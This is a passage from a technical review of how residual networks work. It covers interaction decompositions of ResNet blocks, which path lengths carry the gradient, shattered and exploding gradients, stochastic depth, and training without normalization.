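This is how much block 1 changes what block 2 adds, not the path's own output, f₂(f₁(y₀)). The Möbius decomposition has 2ⁿ terms that add up to the forward output, even with nonlinear branches. However, the terms are not small models that can be run separately. Computing the single eighth-order term of ResNet-18 requires the outputs of all 256 subnetworks.

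### How many blocks act together

Yan and colleagues measured a term's strength by its squared size. For each image, they calculated each order's share of the total strength, leaving out the all-off output. They then averaged the shares over images. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, using the score of the class the full network predicts. The last column gives the shares expected if the 256 outputs were unrelated random numbers.

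| Order | Share of terms | Measured share of strength | Share with random outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 22.0% | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 21.3% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 22.0% | 27.2% | 27.3% |
| 6 | 11.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% |
| 7 | 3.1% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% |

Strength peaks at order 5 in ResNet-18 and at order 10 in ResNet-34. In ResNet-34, the first three orders together account for only about 0.1% of the total strength. Using all 1,000 class scores instead of one gives nearly the same result.

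If all terms were equally strong, the shares would follow the binomial distribution and peak at order 4 in ResNet-18 and order 8 in ResNet-34. Yan and colleagues found that individual terms also get stronger at higher orders. The eighth-order term of ResNet-18 is 32 times as strong as its average first-order term, and the sixteenth-order term of ResNet-34 is 341 times as strong. They concluded that both networks depend mainly on interactions among many branches, and that the peaks do not come only from the larger number of terms at middle orders.

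But terms of higher order also tend to be larger simply because a term of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that independent noise with variance σ² in every output gives a term of order k a noise variance of 2ᵏσ². The paper studied interactions between parts of an input, such as image patches, but the same arithmetic applies to blocks. For random outputs, the expected strength at order k is therefore proportional to 2ᵏ C(n, k), which peaks at orders 5 and 6 for eight blocks and at order 11 for 16.

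The measured spectra lie between the binomial and random cases, closer to the random one. In ResNet-18 the average order, weighted by strength, is 5.0, compared with 4.0 for equal terms and 5.3 for random outputs. In ResNet-34 it is 9.9, compared with 8.0 and 10.7. A peak at order 5 is therefore weak evidence that training taught the network to use blocks in groups of five. Still, the outputs are clearly not random, because random outputs would make the highest-order term 128 times as strong as a first-order term in ResNet-18 and 32,768 times as strong in ResNet-34, far above the measured ratios.

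Yan and colleagues analysed only trained networks. Measuring the same spectrum in networks with random weights would help separate the effect of training from the arithmetic. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison for image patches in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*. They added random noise to the weights of trained networks, including a 20-layer residual network. The noise created interactions concentrated at middle orders, whereas well-trained networks had mostly low-order interactions between patches. Patches and blocks may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a peak at middle orders reflects useful cooperation.

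### Shrinking the branches

According to the small-update argument, joint effects should fade faster than individual ones as the branches shrink. Yan and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth networks without downsampling. If every branch is multiplied by λ, then for small λ a term of order k is at most a constant times λᵏ. They tested the prediction on the trained networks by scaling all the branches without retraining. In the table, agreement is the share of images for which the scaled network predicts the same class as the original.

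| λ | ResNet-18: average order | ResNet-18: agreement | ResNet-34: average order | ResNet-34: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 100% | 9.89 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 4.98 | 93.8% | 9.85 | 92.0% |
| 0.80 | 4.86 | 73.1% | 9.70 | 74.3% |
| 0.50 | 4.31 | 5.2% | 9.26 | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.04 | 0.2% | 7.60 | 0.5% |
| 0.10 | 1.14 | 0.1% | 2.71 | 0.3% |

The average order falls as expected, but the network's predictions change long before it falls far. Halving the branches changes about 95% of the predictions, while the average order in ResNet-34 drops only from 9.89 to 9.26. Low-order terms dominate only when the network's predictions are nothing like the original ones.

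This is a problem for any account that treats the whole output of these two networks as a base plus a few low-order corrections, as the ensemble reading of the Residual Expansion Theorem does. It is less of a problem for the small-update explanation of single deletions, which requires only that one branch makes a small difference when all the others are on. The scaling experiment is also limited because the later layers and the classifier had learned to work with full-sized branches. A network trained with smaller branches might combine low-order interactions with good accuracy.

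### Differences between images

The title *Do ResNets Route?* refers to whether different images depend on different interactions even though every block runs for every image. Yan and colleagues ranked each image's terms by size and compared the top of the rankings between images. They used 10,000 labelled validation images with both networks.

The rankings were very similar across images. Each image's list held the 32 largest of ResNet-18's 255 terms, and the overlap between two lists was the number of terms in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.83 for two images of the same class and 0.82 for images of different classes, compared with 0.07 for random lists. The small difference between same-class and different-class pairs is probably real, because it disappeared when the class labels were shuffled.

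Class mattered more when Yan and colleagues ranked the terms by their effect on the predicted class's score alone. The averages were then 0.42 and 0.32, and guessing an image's class from the image with the most similar list was right 24% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. However, two images of the same class usually share a predicted class, so their lists may be similar partly because they rank effects on the same score. When all 1,000 scores were used, the guesses were right only 0.4% of the time. Yan and colleagues call the pattern "soft routing" around a shared core. They treat the results from all the scores, which show a core much larger than the variation, as the more conservative evidence.

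The networks did not use more complex interactions for harder images either. In ResNet-18, the average interaction order was 4.932 for the quarter of images with the highest loss and 4.928 for the quarter with the lowest. No correlation between the measures of difficulty and complexity exceeded 0.09 in either network.

### Large terms behind a small deletion effect

The strong high-order terms might seem to contradict the finding that a residual network hardly notices the loss of one block. They do not, because deleting block i removes every term whose set contains i:

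v(all) − v(all except i) = Σ_(S containing i) Δ_S

In the "cat" example, deleting block 1 lowers the score from 7 to 2. The loss of 5 is the sum of block 1's own term (2) and the joint term (3).

The terms can also cancel. Suppose the score is 1 with both branches off, 6 with only block 1 on, 7 with only block 2 on, and 7 with both on. The individual terms are 5 and 6, and the joint term is 7 − 6 − 7 + 1 = −5. Deleting block 1 leaves the score at 7 because it removes both its individual term of 5 and the joint term of −5. The two blocks contribute much the same thing, so adding their individual terms counts it twice, and the negative joint term corrects for this. In a network of eight blocks, each deletion removes 128 terms, and their sum can be small even if many of them are large.

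Yan and colleagues' results contain direct evidence of cancellation on this scale. When they added up all the terms of ResNet-18 except the one of order 8, the error was on average 2.7 times the length of the full network's scores. The missing term must be that long, so the other terms cancel most of it. The incomplete sum gave the full network's top class for only 20% of images. For ResNet-34, leaving out one of the 65,535 terms caused an error 6.9 times the length of the scores, and only 2% of the predictions stayed the same.

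Because terms can cancel, the strength of a group of terms is a poor measure of how much the group contributes to the final answer. The largest half of ResNet-34's terms hold 98% of the total strength, but their sum reproduced the full network's prediction for only 0.6% of images. Getting within 10% of the correct scores took 99.5% of the terms on average. ResNet-18 was easier to compress, and its largest 128 terms reproduced 88% of the predictions. The peak in strength at order 5 or 10 therefore does not mean that those interactions contribute most to the classification.

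### Starting from the full network instead

The decomposition starts from a network with every branch off, which leaves only the opening layers, the skip connections with their projections, and the classifier. This reduced network was never trained to classify anything. The low-order terms describe the effect of switching a few branches back on, whereas lesion experiments start from the intact network.

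The calculation can also start from the full network. In the "cat" example, deleting block 1 changes the score by −5 and deleting block 2 changes it by −4. Together these would bring the score from 7 to −2, but the actual score with both off is 1, so the joint term is 3. That is the same size as before, but the individual terms have grown from 2 and 1 to 5 and 4. The joint term therefore accounts for 9/50 of the strength, or 18%, compared with 9/14, or 64%, when measured from the all-off network. Both descriptions are exact, so whether the network looks mainly cooperative or mainly additive depends on the starting point.

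This problem is familiar in other fields that use these decompositions. *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) notes that any starting point gives an exact decomposition, but a well-chosen one needs far fewer terms for a good approximation. Geneticists studying how mutations combine face a similar choice between measuring effects from one reference sequence and averaging them over all backgrounds. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* points out that the two descriptions are exactly equivalent.

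When only a small part of a network is removed, adding up a score for each removed component can predict the combined effect well. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, switched off random sets of convolutional filters, 10% of them in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 5% in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each image, they gave every filter a fixed score and predicted the effect of a removal by adding up the scores. These predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects of removing new sets of filters. A filter is much smaller than a block, so the result does not directly transfer to block deletions. They also warned that setting weights to zero pushes a network's activations outside their normal range, a concern that applies even more to a network with most of its branches off.

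Adding up the damage from deleting whole blocks one at a time can fail to predict the damage from deleting just a few together. *Searching for Task-Specific Vision Paths* (2026) tested this on the image-processing part of a vision-language model, starting with all its blocks on. Skipping one block lowered accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, skipping two by 0.95, three by 2.97 and four by 3.72, although the blocks had seemed safe to skip individually. The deletions in the 2016 experiments may have interacted in the same way, but the published average error curves do not show how much of the damage came from such interactions and how much from each deletion alone.

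The networks that Yan and colleagues studied are also shallower than those of 2016. ResNet-18 has two blocks in each stage, while the CIFAR-10 network of Veit and colleagues had 18. Branches tend to be smaller relative to the running total in long stages, so low-order terms might matter more in the deeper network. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 show no sign of this, since the average order is about 62% of the number of blocks in both, but two fairly shallow networks cannot establish a trend.

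Running every on/off combination of blocks in a 54-block network would take 1.8 × 10¹⁶ runs per image, and Yan and colleagues say that deeper networks will need efficient ways to estimate high-order interactions. Measuring every individual effect and every pairwise interaction with all other blocks left on, as in normal use, would take only 1,486 runs per image. These are one run of the intact network, 54 with a single block deleted and 1,431 with a pair deleted. The total is less than a fortieth of the runs that each image needed on ResNet-34.

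## Which path lengths carry the gradient

A nonlinear network's gradient is an exact sum with one term for each path, although its output can't be split into separate contributions from each path. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) derives the same sum by writing the whole backward pass as one system of linear equations. The algebra alone does not determine which terms are large. Veit and colleagues tried to measure this and concluded that almost all of the gradient comes from paths much shorter than average.

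### Following one path at a time

Veit and colleagues started with a trained 54-block network for CIFAR-10. They ran a batch of training images forward through the whole network, then picked k blocks at random for the backward pass. In those k blocks they sent the gradient back only through the residual branch, and in the other 54 − k only through the skip connection. The gradient that reached the input had therefore followed a single path of length k. They recorded its norm, or magnitude, and took 1,000 such measurements for each k.

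The gradient norm fell roughly exponentially as k, the number of residual branches on the path, grew. This is the vanishing gradient problem. A path through k branches multiplies k matrices of derivatives, and each one seems to shrink the gradient by a similar factor. But there are far more paths of medium length than short ones, so many tiny gradients could add up to a large one. To account for this, Veit and colleagues multiplied the average norm at each length by the number of paths of that length.

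Almost all of the total gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 convolutional layers. These effective paths make up 0.45% of all paths, or about 81 trillion. Paths longer than about 20 blocks, including the typical path of 27 blocks, contributed no noticeable gradient. Veit and colleagues concluded that residual networks avoid the vanishing gradient problem by providing short paths, rather than solving it by preserving the gradient through their entire depth. They also retrained a network on short paths to check this.

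A thousand samples are few compared with the 96 billion paths of length 11. They are enough to estimate the average gradient well if paths of the same length carry similar gradients, but not if a small minority carry far more than the rest.

### A simple model of the curve

A model with one adjustable number reproduces the measured range. Suppose every branch multiplies the norm of the gradient by the same factor β, and every skip connection leaves it unchanged. A path of length k then delivers βᵏ, and the norms of all paths of length k add up to

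C(n, k) βᵏ

The total over all lengths is (1 + β)ⁿ. Dividing by it gives the share of each length:

C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p = β / (1 + β)

This is the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The plain path count is the special case β = 1, where the coin is fair.

Veit and colleagues did not report a value for β, so these numbers are only an illustration. If β = 0.25, then p = 0.2, and for 54 blocks the mean path length is 10.8 with a standard deviation of about 2.9. Paths within two standard deviations of the mean, from about 5 to 17 blocks long, account for 97.5% of the total, and paths longer than 20 blocks account for only 0.1%.

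There are about 20,000 times as many paths of length 27 as of length 11, but each passes through 16 more branches, which makes its gradient about 4.3 billion times smaller. Together, the paths of length 27 therefore carry about 211,000 times less gradient than those of length 11.

The factor can differ between blocks. If block i has the factor β_i, the mean length is the sum of β_i/(1 + β_i) over all blocks. De and Smith's analysis of batch normalization provides such factors for an untrained network. In block ℓ of their simplified design, the features have a standard deviation of √ℓ. Normalization divides the features by this number in the forward pass, so it also divides the gradient by it in the backward pass. The ReLU and the random weights leave the gradient's size unchanged on average, so β_ℓ = 1/√ℓ. For 54 blocks, this gives a mean length of about 10.2, near the middle of the measured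 range, with no fitted parameters. The calculation ignores the downsampling blocks and the effects of training, so the close match may be partly luck.

In both versions of the model, the range of 5 to 17 need not apply to other residual networks. If β stayed at 0.25, the mean length in a network of 500 blocks would be 100. If β shrank in proportion to 1/n, the mean would approach a constant as the network got deeper. Chang and colleagues' finding that branch outputs shrink as blocks are added suggests behavior closer to the second case, but Veit and colleagues measured only one network.

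### The same peak from a spin glass

Littwin and Wolf arrived at the same peak using a model from physics called a spin glass, a disordered magnet in which many small magnets, or spins, interact at random in groups. Choromanska and colleagues had earlier shown that, under strong simplifying assumptions, the loss of a plain ReLU network has the same mathematical form. The weights correspond to the spins, and a path through r layers of weights corresponds to an interaction among r spins.

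A residual network has paths of many lengths, so Littwin and Wolf used a spin glass with interactions among groups of many sizes. For a fully connected network of p layers, they found that the influence of paths of length r on the loss is proportional to

C(p − 1, r − 1) βʳ

Here β depends on the width of the layers, the typical size of the weights, the number of distinct weights and the probability that a ReLU is on. In very deep networks, the peak lies at a fraction β/(1 + β) of the depth, as in the coin model, and nearly all of the influence lies in a narrow band around it. With a common choice of starting weights, β equals the probability that a ReLU is on. The peak is then below half the depth, and if half the ReLUs are on, it is at a third of the depth.

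The agreement with the 2016 measurement is weaker support than it looks, because both calculations make the influence of each path length proportional to the number of paths of that length. In Littwin and Wolf's analysis, this follows from assuming that the network has a limited set of distinct weights spread evenly over its connections. Many paths then multiply exactly the same weights, so their contributions reinforce one another. Veit and colleagues introduced the proportionality directly by multiplying the average norm by the path count.

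Littwin and Wolf also claimed that the peak moves towards longer paths during training. Larger weights mean a larger β, which favours long paths. In networks with batch normalization, the learned multiplier on each normalized channel has the same effect. These multipliers start at 1, while the normalization divides by increasingly large numbers in later layers, so very short paths dominate at first.

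To show why the multipliers should grow, they analysed a network with a single skip connection, which has paths of only two lengths. They assumed that slightly changing a multiplier in one of the skipped layers would not change the loss, and proved that after one small training step on the weights, this multiplier will grow if the long paths supply a larger gradient than the short ones. The long paths should supply more once the short paths have learned most of what they can. A residual network would then be easy to train because it starts out shallow, and its accuracy would come from the depth it gains later.

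The proof rests on assumptions that Littwin and Wolf say "do not hold". For example, it assumes that the inputs to different paths are independent random numbers, although all the paths that start from one pixel have the same input. It also assumes that each ReLU is on or off at random, independently of the others. The experiments are small, and neither measured the gradient by path length. In one, the multipliers rose during training in a 10-layer residual network trained to tell 50 clouds of random points apart. In the other, the weights grew in a network without batch normalization. Larger multipliers also enlarge the running total, and the next normalization divides by its size, so β may grow much less than the multipliers.

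### Adding norms ignores direction

Multiplying the average norm by the number of paths assumes that all the gradients point in the same direction. If N vectors of length 1 are aligned, their sum has length N. If their directions are unrelated, the sum has a typical length of √N, and if they oppose one another, it can be zero. The 2016 calculation therefore gives an upper limit for each path length, and the possible overestimate grows with the number of paths. If the directions were unrelated, the calculation would overestimate the total by a factor of about 157 for the 24,804 paths of length 3 and about 309,000 for the paths of length 11. Only one path skips every branch, so its contribution would be exact.

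For uncorrelated paths, the squared norms add up instead of the norms. The squared contribution of length k is then proportional to

C(n, k) β²ᵏ

This is the same model with β² in place of β. With β = 0.25 and 54 blocks, p falls from 1/5 to 1/17, and the peak moves from 10 or 11 blocks to 3. The table compares the two cases.

| Path length | Share of all paths | Share of summed norms | Share of squared gradient if paths are uncorrelated |
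|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 0.0006% | 3.8% |
| 1–4 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 75.1% |
| 5–17 | 0.45% | 97.5% | 21.1% |
| 18–54 | 99.55% | 1.5% | almost 0 |

Both calculations indicate that long paths contribute little, the second more strongly. But the range of 5 to 17 blocks depends on the gradients being aligned. If they are uncorrelated, most of the gradient comes from even shorter paths.

In untrained networks, the uncorrelated case is the better description. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed that with random starting weights, the products of the weights along any two different unit-to-unit paths are uncorrelated. In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) summed the contributions of the paths of each length, including their directions, in untrained fully connected networks of 48 blocks. Short paths dominated, and smaller branches shifted the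 balance towards even shorter ones. Everett explains how the sums grow with depth by treating the paths of each length as steps in a random walk, which gives the √N rule. The argument's assumptions also passed checks on two sizes of the language model GPT-2, before and after training.

Training could make the paths of a residual image network more alike. Li and Papyan found that the branches of different blocks in trained networks tend to stretch the same directions. Paths of equal length through such branches would carry similar gradients, so their sum would grow faster than √N. Veit and colleagues measured a trained 54-block network, so its true distribution probably lies between the last two columns of the table.

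### Summing the paths exactly

A method for speeding up training can be used to measure the sums directly. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*, compute the gradient in rounds, without listing individual paths. They start by carrying the gradient from the output to every block through skip connections alone. In each round, they send the current estimate at every block back through that block's branch, carry the results further back along the skip connections, and add them to the skip-only gradient. After k rounds, the estimate is the sum over all paths with at most k branches. The change in round k is therefore the vector sum over all paths with exactly k branches, including any cancellation between them.

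Fagnou and colleagues followed these sums through training and found that the skip-only path contributed a large part of the total norm throughout, in all the models they examined. This is hard to reconcile with the column of summed norms, where the skip-only path supplies less than a hundred-thousandth of the total. They also trained a 54-block network on CIFAR-10 with four rounds, so that no gradient passed through more than four branches on its way to a block. The network performed as well as it did with ordinary backpropagation.

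Part of the difference from the 2016 result arises because Fagnou and colleagues measured the gradient for the weights of the whole network, while Veit and colleagues measured the gradient that reaches the input. The gradient for a block's weights passes only through the blocks after it, so the only possible path length for the last block is zero. With β = 0.25 and summed norms, the mean path length is 5.4 halfway back through the network, compared with 10.8 at the input. Most of the weights therefore receive their gradient through shorter paths than the range of 5 to 17 suggests.

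The results also support Littwin and Wolf's claim that longer paths contribute more as training goes on. Later in training, the estimates needed more rounds to match the true gradient. The results do not confirm that growing multipliers are the cause. Fagnou and colleagues give a simpler interpretation, that layers first learn separately through the skip connections and later come to use one another's features.

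Veit and colleagues wrote that the effective paths supply the gradient during training, but they measured the gradient only after training. If the gradient shifts to longer paths as a network trains, their measurement overstates the typical path length earlier in training, when the network did most of its learning.

### A stricter measure of effective depth

Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, found much higher effective depths than Veit and colleagues, mostly because they counted much smaller contributions. Their definition compares two imaginary training runs from the same starting weights. One run uses the full gradient, while the other leaves out every term that passes through m or more branches. The effective depth is one more than the largest m for which the two runs' final weights differ by more than a small threshold in at least one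 layer.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because the number of terms grows exponentially with depth, so Philipp and his co-authors estimated the largest effect that long terms could have had. For each branch they used the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They then added the lengths of the terms as if all the terms pointed in the same direction, and did the same across images and training steps. Their threshold for the total was 10⁻⁶. They expected this method to overestimate the effective depth, and gave that as the reason their values for residual networks were "much higher" than the 2016 ones.

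Veit and colleagues looked for the path lengths that supply almost all of the gradient, whereas Philipp and colleagues looked for the longest terms that had any detectable effect. In the coin model with β = 0.25, almost all of the summed norm comes from paths of up to 17 blocks, but paths of 26 blocks or more still supply over a millionth of it. The effective depth for the same gradient could therefore be 34 layers or 52, depending on the cutoff.

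Philipp and his co-authors also studied fully connected networks with 51 layers of weights, and they divided them into paths differently. They wrote each layer as the function it computed before training plus the change made by training. At each layer, a path either goes through the change or takes the original function as if it were a skip connection. This method, which they called the residual trick, let them measure the effective depth of plain networks too.

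In these CIFAR-10 experiments, no plain network reached an effective depth equal to its number of layers. With one exception, adding skip connections raised the effective depth. A residual network is therefore "relatively shallow" only compared with its own number of layers, and it can still be effectively deeper than a plain network of the same size.

They also checked some of the plain networks without using effective depth. They replaced the lower layers of a trained network with a linear approximation, which removes any complicated interaction between those layers. After they reduced one network from 51 layers to 15, it clearly outperformed two of the other original 51-layer networks. So plain networks can also behave as if they were much shallower than they are.

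Philipp and his co-authors acknowledge weaknesses in their measure. A deep network of only linear layers can score highly, even though a single layer could do the same job. Large steps early in training inflate the score without improving the network. Treating a layer of weights and the ReLU after it as one step instead of two can change the result.

### Direct flow through the skip connections

He and colleagues explain why gradients survive in residual networks using only the path that skips every branch, which is the 1 in their gradient formula. The branches could cancel this term only by contributing exactly −1, which He and colleagues thought unlikely to happen for every image in a batch.

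How much the skip-only path matters depends on how the gradients from the other paths add up. In the coin model, its contribution is negligible if the gradients from all the paths are aligned, and about a fifth as large as the whole gradient if they are uncorrelated. Fagnou and colleagues' finding that it remains large is therefore good evidence for He and colleagues' explanation. It also counts against the 2016 paper's claim that residual networks do not preserve the gradient through their entire depth, since the gradient does cross the entire depth, mainly through the skip connections.

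He and colleagues also tested the effect of obstructing the skip connections. Replacing all of them in the 110-layer network with learned 1×1 convolutions raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.61% to 12.22%. In another version, a learned gate scaled each skip connection and left the residual branch unscaled. The error was 12.86% when the gates started half open, but 6.91% when they started almost fully open. Training error rose as well, which shows that the obstructed networks were harder to train, even though the convolutions and gates could have learned to pass their input through unchanged.

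These experiments show that training needs clear skip connections, but they do not show which paths make those connections important. A path of length 5 in a 54-block network uses 49 skip connections, so obstructing skip connections damages the short paths almost as much as the skip-only path. The results therefore fit the direct-flow and short-path explanations equally well.

### Gradients that grow, and gradients that disagree

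Both explanations treat vanishing gradients as the danger that skip connections remove, but other researchers found different problems in plain networks. Philipp and his co-authors compared the size of the gradient with the size of the features. By this measure, the gradient exploded in plain networks that combined batch normalization with ReLU. They proved that skip connections slow this growth. If a branch on its own would multiply the gradient by r, where r is slightly above 1, adding a skip connection whose output is s times as large as the branch's reduces the factor to about

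1 + (r − 1) / (s² + 1)

With r = 1.2 and s = 3, the factor falls from 1.2 to 1.02. Over 54 blocks, the gradient grows about threefold instead of nearly 19,000-fold. The s² comes from Pythagoras's theorem, which applies because the proof assumes that the outputs of the skip connection and the branch are uncorrelated.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a problem that can occur even when gradients are neither too large nor too small. They studied how similar the gradients are for different inputs. In their simplest experiment, an untrained network took a single number as input, and they computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one point to the next. In a plain 24-layer network, it looked like white noise, with no relation between the gradients at neighbouring points. They called this a shattered gradient. The gradient of a 50-layer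 residual network was between these two extremes.

Their theory follows the gradients of two images backwards through a plain network. Each layer has N units, and its random weights have variance 2/N. Half of the ReLUs are on for each image, and a quarter are on for both. Going back through one layer multiplies the average squared gradient of either image by

N · (2/N) · 1/2 = 1

so the gradients keep their size. The covariance, which measures how far the two gradients agree, includes only the units that are on for both images, and its factor is

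N · (2/N) · 1/4 = 1/2

After L layers, the correlation between the gradients for different images is 1/2ᴸ, or about 10⁻¹⁵ for 50 layers. Training averages the gradients over a batch of images, and gradients this weakly correlated mostly cancel out.

A skip connection adds 1 to both factors, making them 2 and 3/2. The correlation still declines exponentially, but each block multiplies it by 3/4 instead of 1/2. Batch normalization slows the decline to about 1/√L by making the later branches small relative to the running total. For a residual network of 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if every branch is also multiplied by 0.1.

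Each branch that a path enters halves the correlation between the gradients of two images. Gradients from short paths are therefore largely similar across a batch, while those from long paths mostly cancel when averaged. The norm of a single path's gradient does not capture this effect, so weight updates should depend even more on short paths than their gradient norms alone would imply.

Shattering could also explain why Kaiming He and colleagues' deep plain networks trained badly even though their gradients were a healthy size. Balduzzi and colleagues found that, in untrained convolutional networks of up to 50 layers, the average gradient over a batch of CIFAR-10 images shrank much faster with depth in plain networks than in residual ones. Their theory covers only the start of training. They expected shattering to decrease as a network learns, but left open how it affects the rest of training.

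### Training deep networks without skip connections

If shattering is the main problem, preventing it should make deep plain networks trainable. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this with starting weights that make a network linear at first. They gave each layer both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) as inputs, with weights W for the first and −W for the second. Since

W · ReLU(x) − W · ReLU(−x) = W x

the network begins as a chain of linear layers, whose gradient is the same for every image. As training changes the two sets of weights separately, the network becomes nonlinear.

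With this "looks linear" start, plain networks of up to 198 layers trained about as well as residual networks on CIFAR-10. An ordinary plain network of 198 layers had an accuracy below 40%, which is what a linear model reaches. In fully connected ReLU networks with 51 layers of weights, Philipp and his co-authors found that the error on the training images fell from 19.24% with ordinary starting weights to 0.008% with "looks linear" ones.

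If paths are counted by layers, these results count against the suggestion by Veit and colleagues that very deep networks seem to need short paths for training, because a plain network has only one path, which runs through every layer. However, the residual trick gives the same network many paths, because its original linear layers can act as skip connections. At the start of training, each layer has changed very little, so the gradient passes almost entirely through the original linear functions. On this reading, these networks also begin with short paths, even though they have no skip connections. The evidence then shows that a deep network needs an easy route for the gradient at the start of training, and that a skip connection is one of several ways to provide it.

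Everett says the skip-only path preserves the gradient's rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the gradient can vary. On a long path, matrix multiplications and ReLUs reduce the rank even when the gradient keeps its size, so the gradient that arrives is confined to a few directions.

Everett trained fully connected residual networks of many depths and starting weight scales on CIFAR-10. When normalization came after each addition, deep networks with large starting weights had an effective rank of only 1–2% of their width, and their accuracy fell towards chance. With normalization at the start of each branch instead, the effective rank stayed above 20% of width and every network trained.

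Small branches protect the rank by shifting the gradient towards short paths. But Everett argues that long paths encourage layers to build on one another's outputs, so a network that learns almost entirely through short paths may behave more like a collection of separate layers. Many large language models leave their branches at full strength even though several theories imply that they should be scaled down, and Everett suggests that the stronger branches may improve performance. The experiments measured rank and whether the networks could be trained, so they do not test whether long paths bring this benefit.

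## Training with only short paths, and without them

Veit and his co-authors trained a new network using only short paths to test whether a network needs its long paths while it is learning. Measuring gradients in an already trained network cannot show this.

### Training 23 blocks at a time

For each batch of images, Veit and colleagues picked exactly 23 of the 54 blocks at random and ran only those, forwards and backwards. The other 31 passed their input on unchanged. A set of 23 blocks has about 8.4 million paths, with an average length of 11.5 blocks. This is near the middle of the range of 5 to 17 blocks that had supplied almost all the gradient in the ordinary network. Because the choice changed with every batch, each block was still trained on about 43% of the batches.

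The new network had an error of 5.96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.10% for the network trained normally. Veit and his co-authors found no statistically significant difference and concluded that only the effective paths are needed.

The gap is 14 of the 10,000 test images, and two training runs of the same network can easily differ by that much. *Multi-Residual Networks* reports a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points over five runs of a 110-layer network of the same type. But training without long paths might still have lowered accuracy by half a point without being detected, because with 10,000 test images, sampling error alone makes the difference between two such networks uncertain by about 0.3 points.

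The two sets of path lengths also match less closely than they seem to. The range of 5 to 17 comes from weighting each path length by the gradient it carries, while the average of 11.5 counts all paths equally. Gradients presumably shrink along the paths of the smaller network too. If every branch shrinks them to a quarter of their size, the gradient-weighted average path length for 23 blocks is only 4.6. The network probably learned through even shorter paths than Veit and colleagues intended, which makes its low error more impressive.

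### Stochastic depth

The retraining test is a variant of stochastic depth, the method that Huang, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016). They wanted to train a short network and use a deep one. In their method, block ℓ of L stays active in a given batch with probability

p_ℓ = 1 − (ℓ/L)(1 − p_L)

The probability p_ℓ that block ℓ is active in a training batch falls linearly from nearly 1 at the first block to p_L at the last. Early blocks are kept more often because they extract simple features that later blocks depend on. With p_L = 0.5 and 54 blocks, about 40 are active in an average batch. At test time all 54 run, and the network multiplies each branch's output by p_ℓ to compensate for the branch's absence from some of the training.

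Huang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on several datasets. The table gives test errors.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.41% | 5.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.76% | 24.98% |
| ImageNet | 21.78% | 21.98% |

"Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth" gives two reasons why the method improved results on the CIFAR datasets. Shorter networks deliver stronger gradients to the early layers, and training a different subnetwork on each batch resembles training an ensemble. The paper also notes that stochastic depth acts as a regularizer, which makes overfitting harder. Random deletions stop blocks from relying too closely on one another, much as dropout does for single units. Regularization fits the results well, since the method helped most on the small datasets and not at all on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images as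 CIFAR-10. With stochastic depth, a network of over 1,200 layers had an error of 4.91% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.93% for the 1,202-layer network that Kaiming He and colleagues trained, which overfitted.

This confounds the 2016 retraining test. Running 23 blocks at a time removes the long paths, which might raise the error, but it also regularizes the network, which should lower it. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that these effects could cancel. With about 40 active blocks, the error fell by more than a point. When they lowered p_L to 0.2, which leaves about 32 blocks active, the error returned to the level of ordinary training. A tie at 23 blocks could likewise mean that regularization helped about as much as training less of the network at once hurt.

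A better control would restrict the gradient and leave the forward pass unchanged. Fagnou and colleagues did this by training a network with at most four branches per gradient path. All the blocks ran in every forward pass, so the network's good performance cannot have come from missing blocks. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the original test that training can work without long gradient paths.

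Neither experiment shows that a network can do without long paths when it makes a prediction. Networks trained with stochastic depth run all their blocks at test time, so the average path is 27 blocks long again. Veit and his co-authors do not say how many blocks they ran when testing their retrained network, but if they followed the usual procedure, they ran all 54 and used the short subnetworks only for training.

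### Networks with short paths that fail to train

De and Smith found that the size of the branches can determine whether a deep residual network trains at all. Every residual network of n blocks has the same 2ⁿ paths, including short ones, whatever the size of its branches, so having short paths is not enough for training.

They removed batch normalization from residual networks and put a single learned multiplier, α, at the end of each branch. They called this method SkipInit and tested several starting values of α. In another version, they used no multiplier and instead divided the output of every block, including the skip connection, by √2. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10, where d is the number of blocks and a dash means that training failed at every learning rate they tried.

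| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalization, α = 1 | 93.0% | – | – |
| No normalization, block output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | – |
| No normalization, α = 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| No normalization, α = 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

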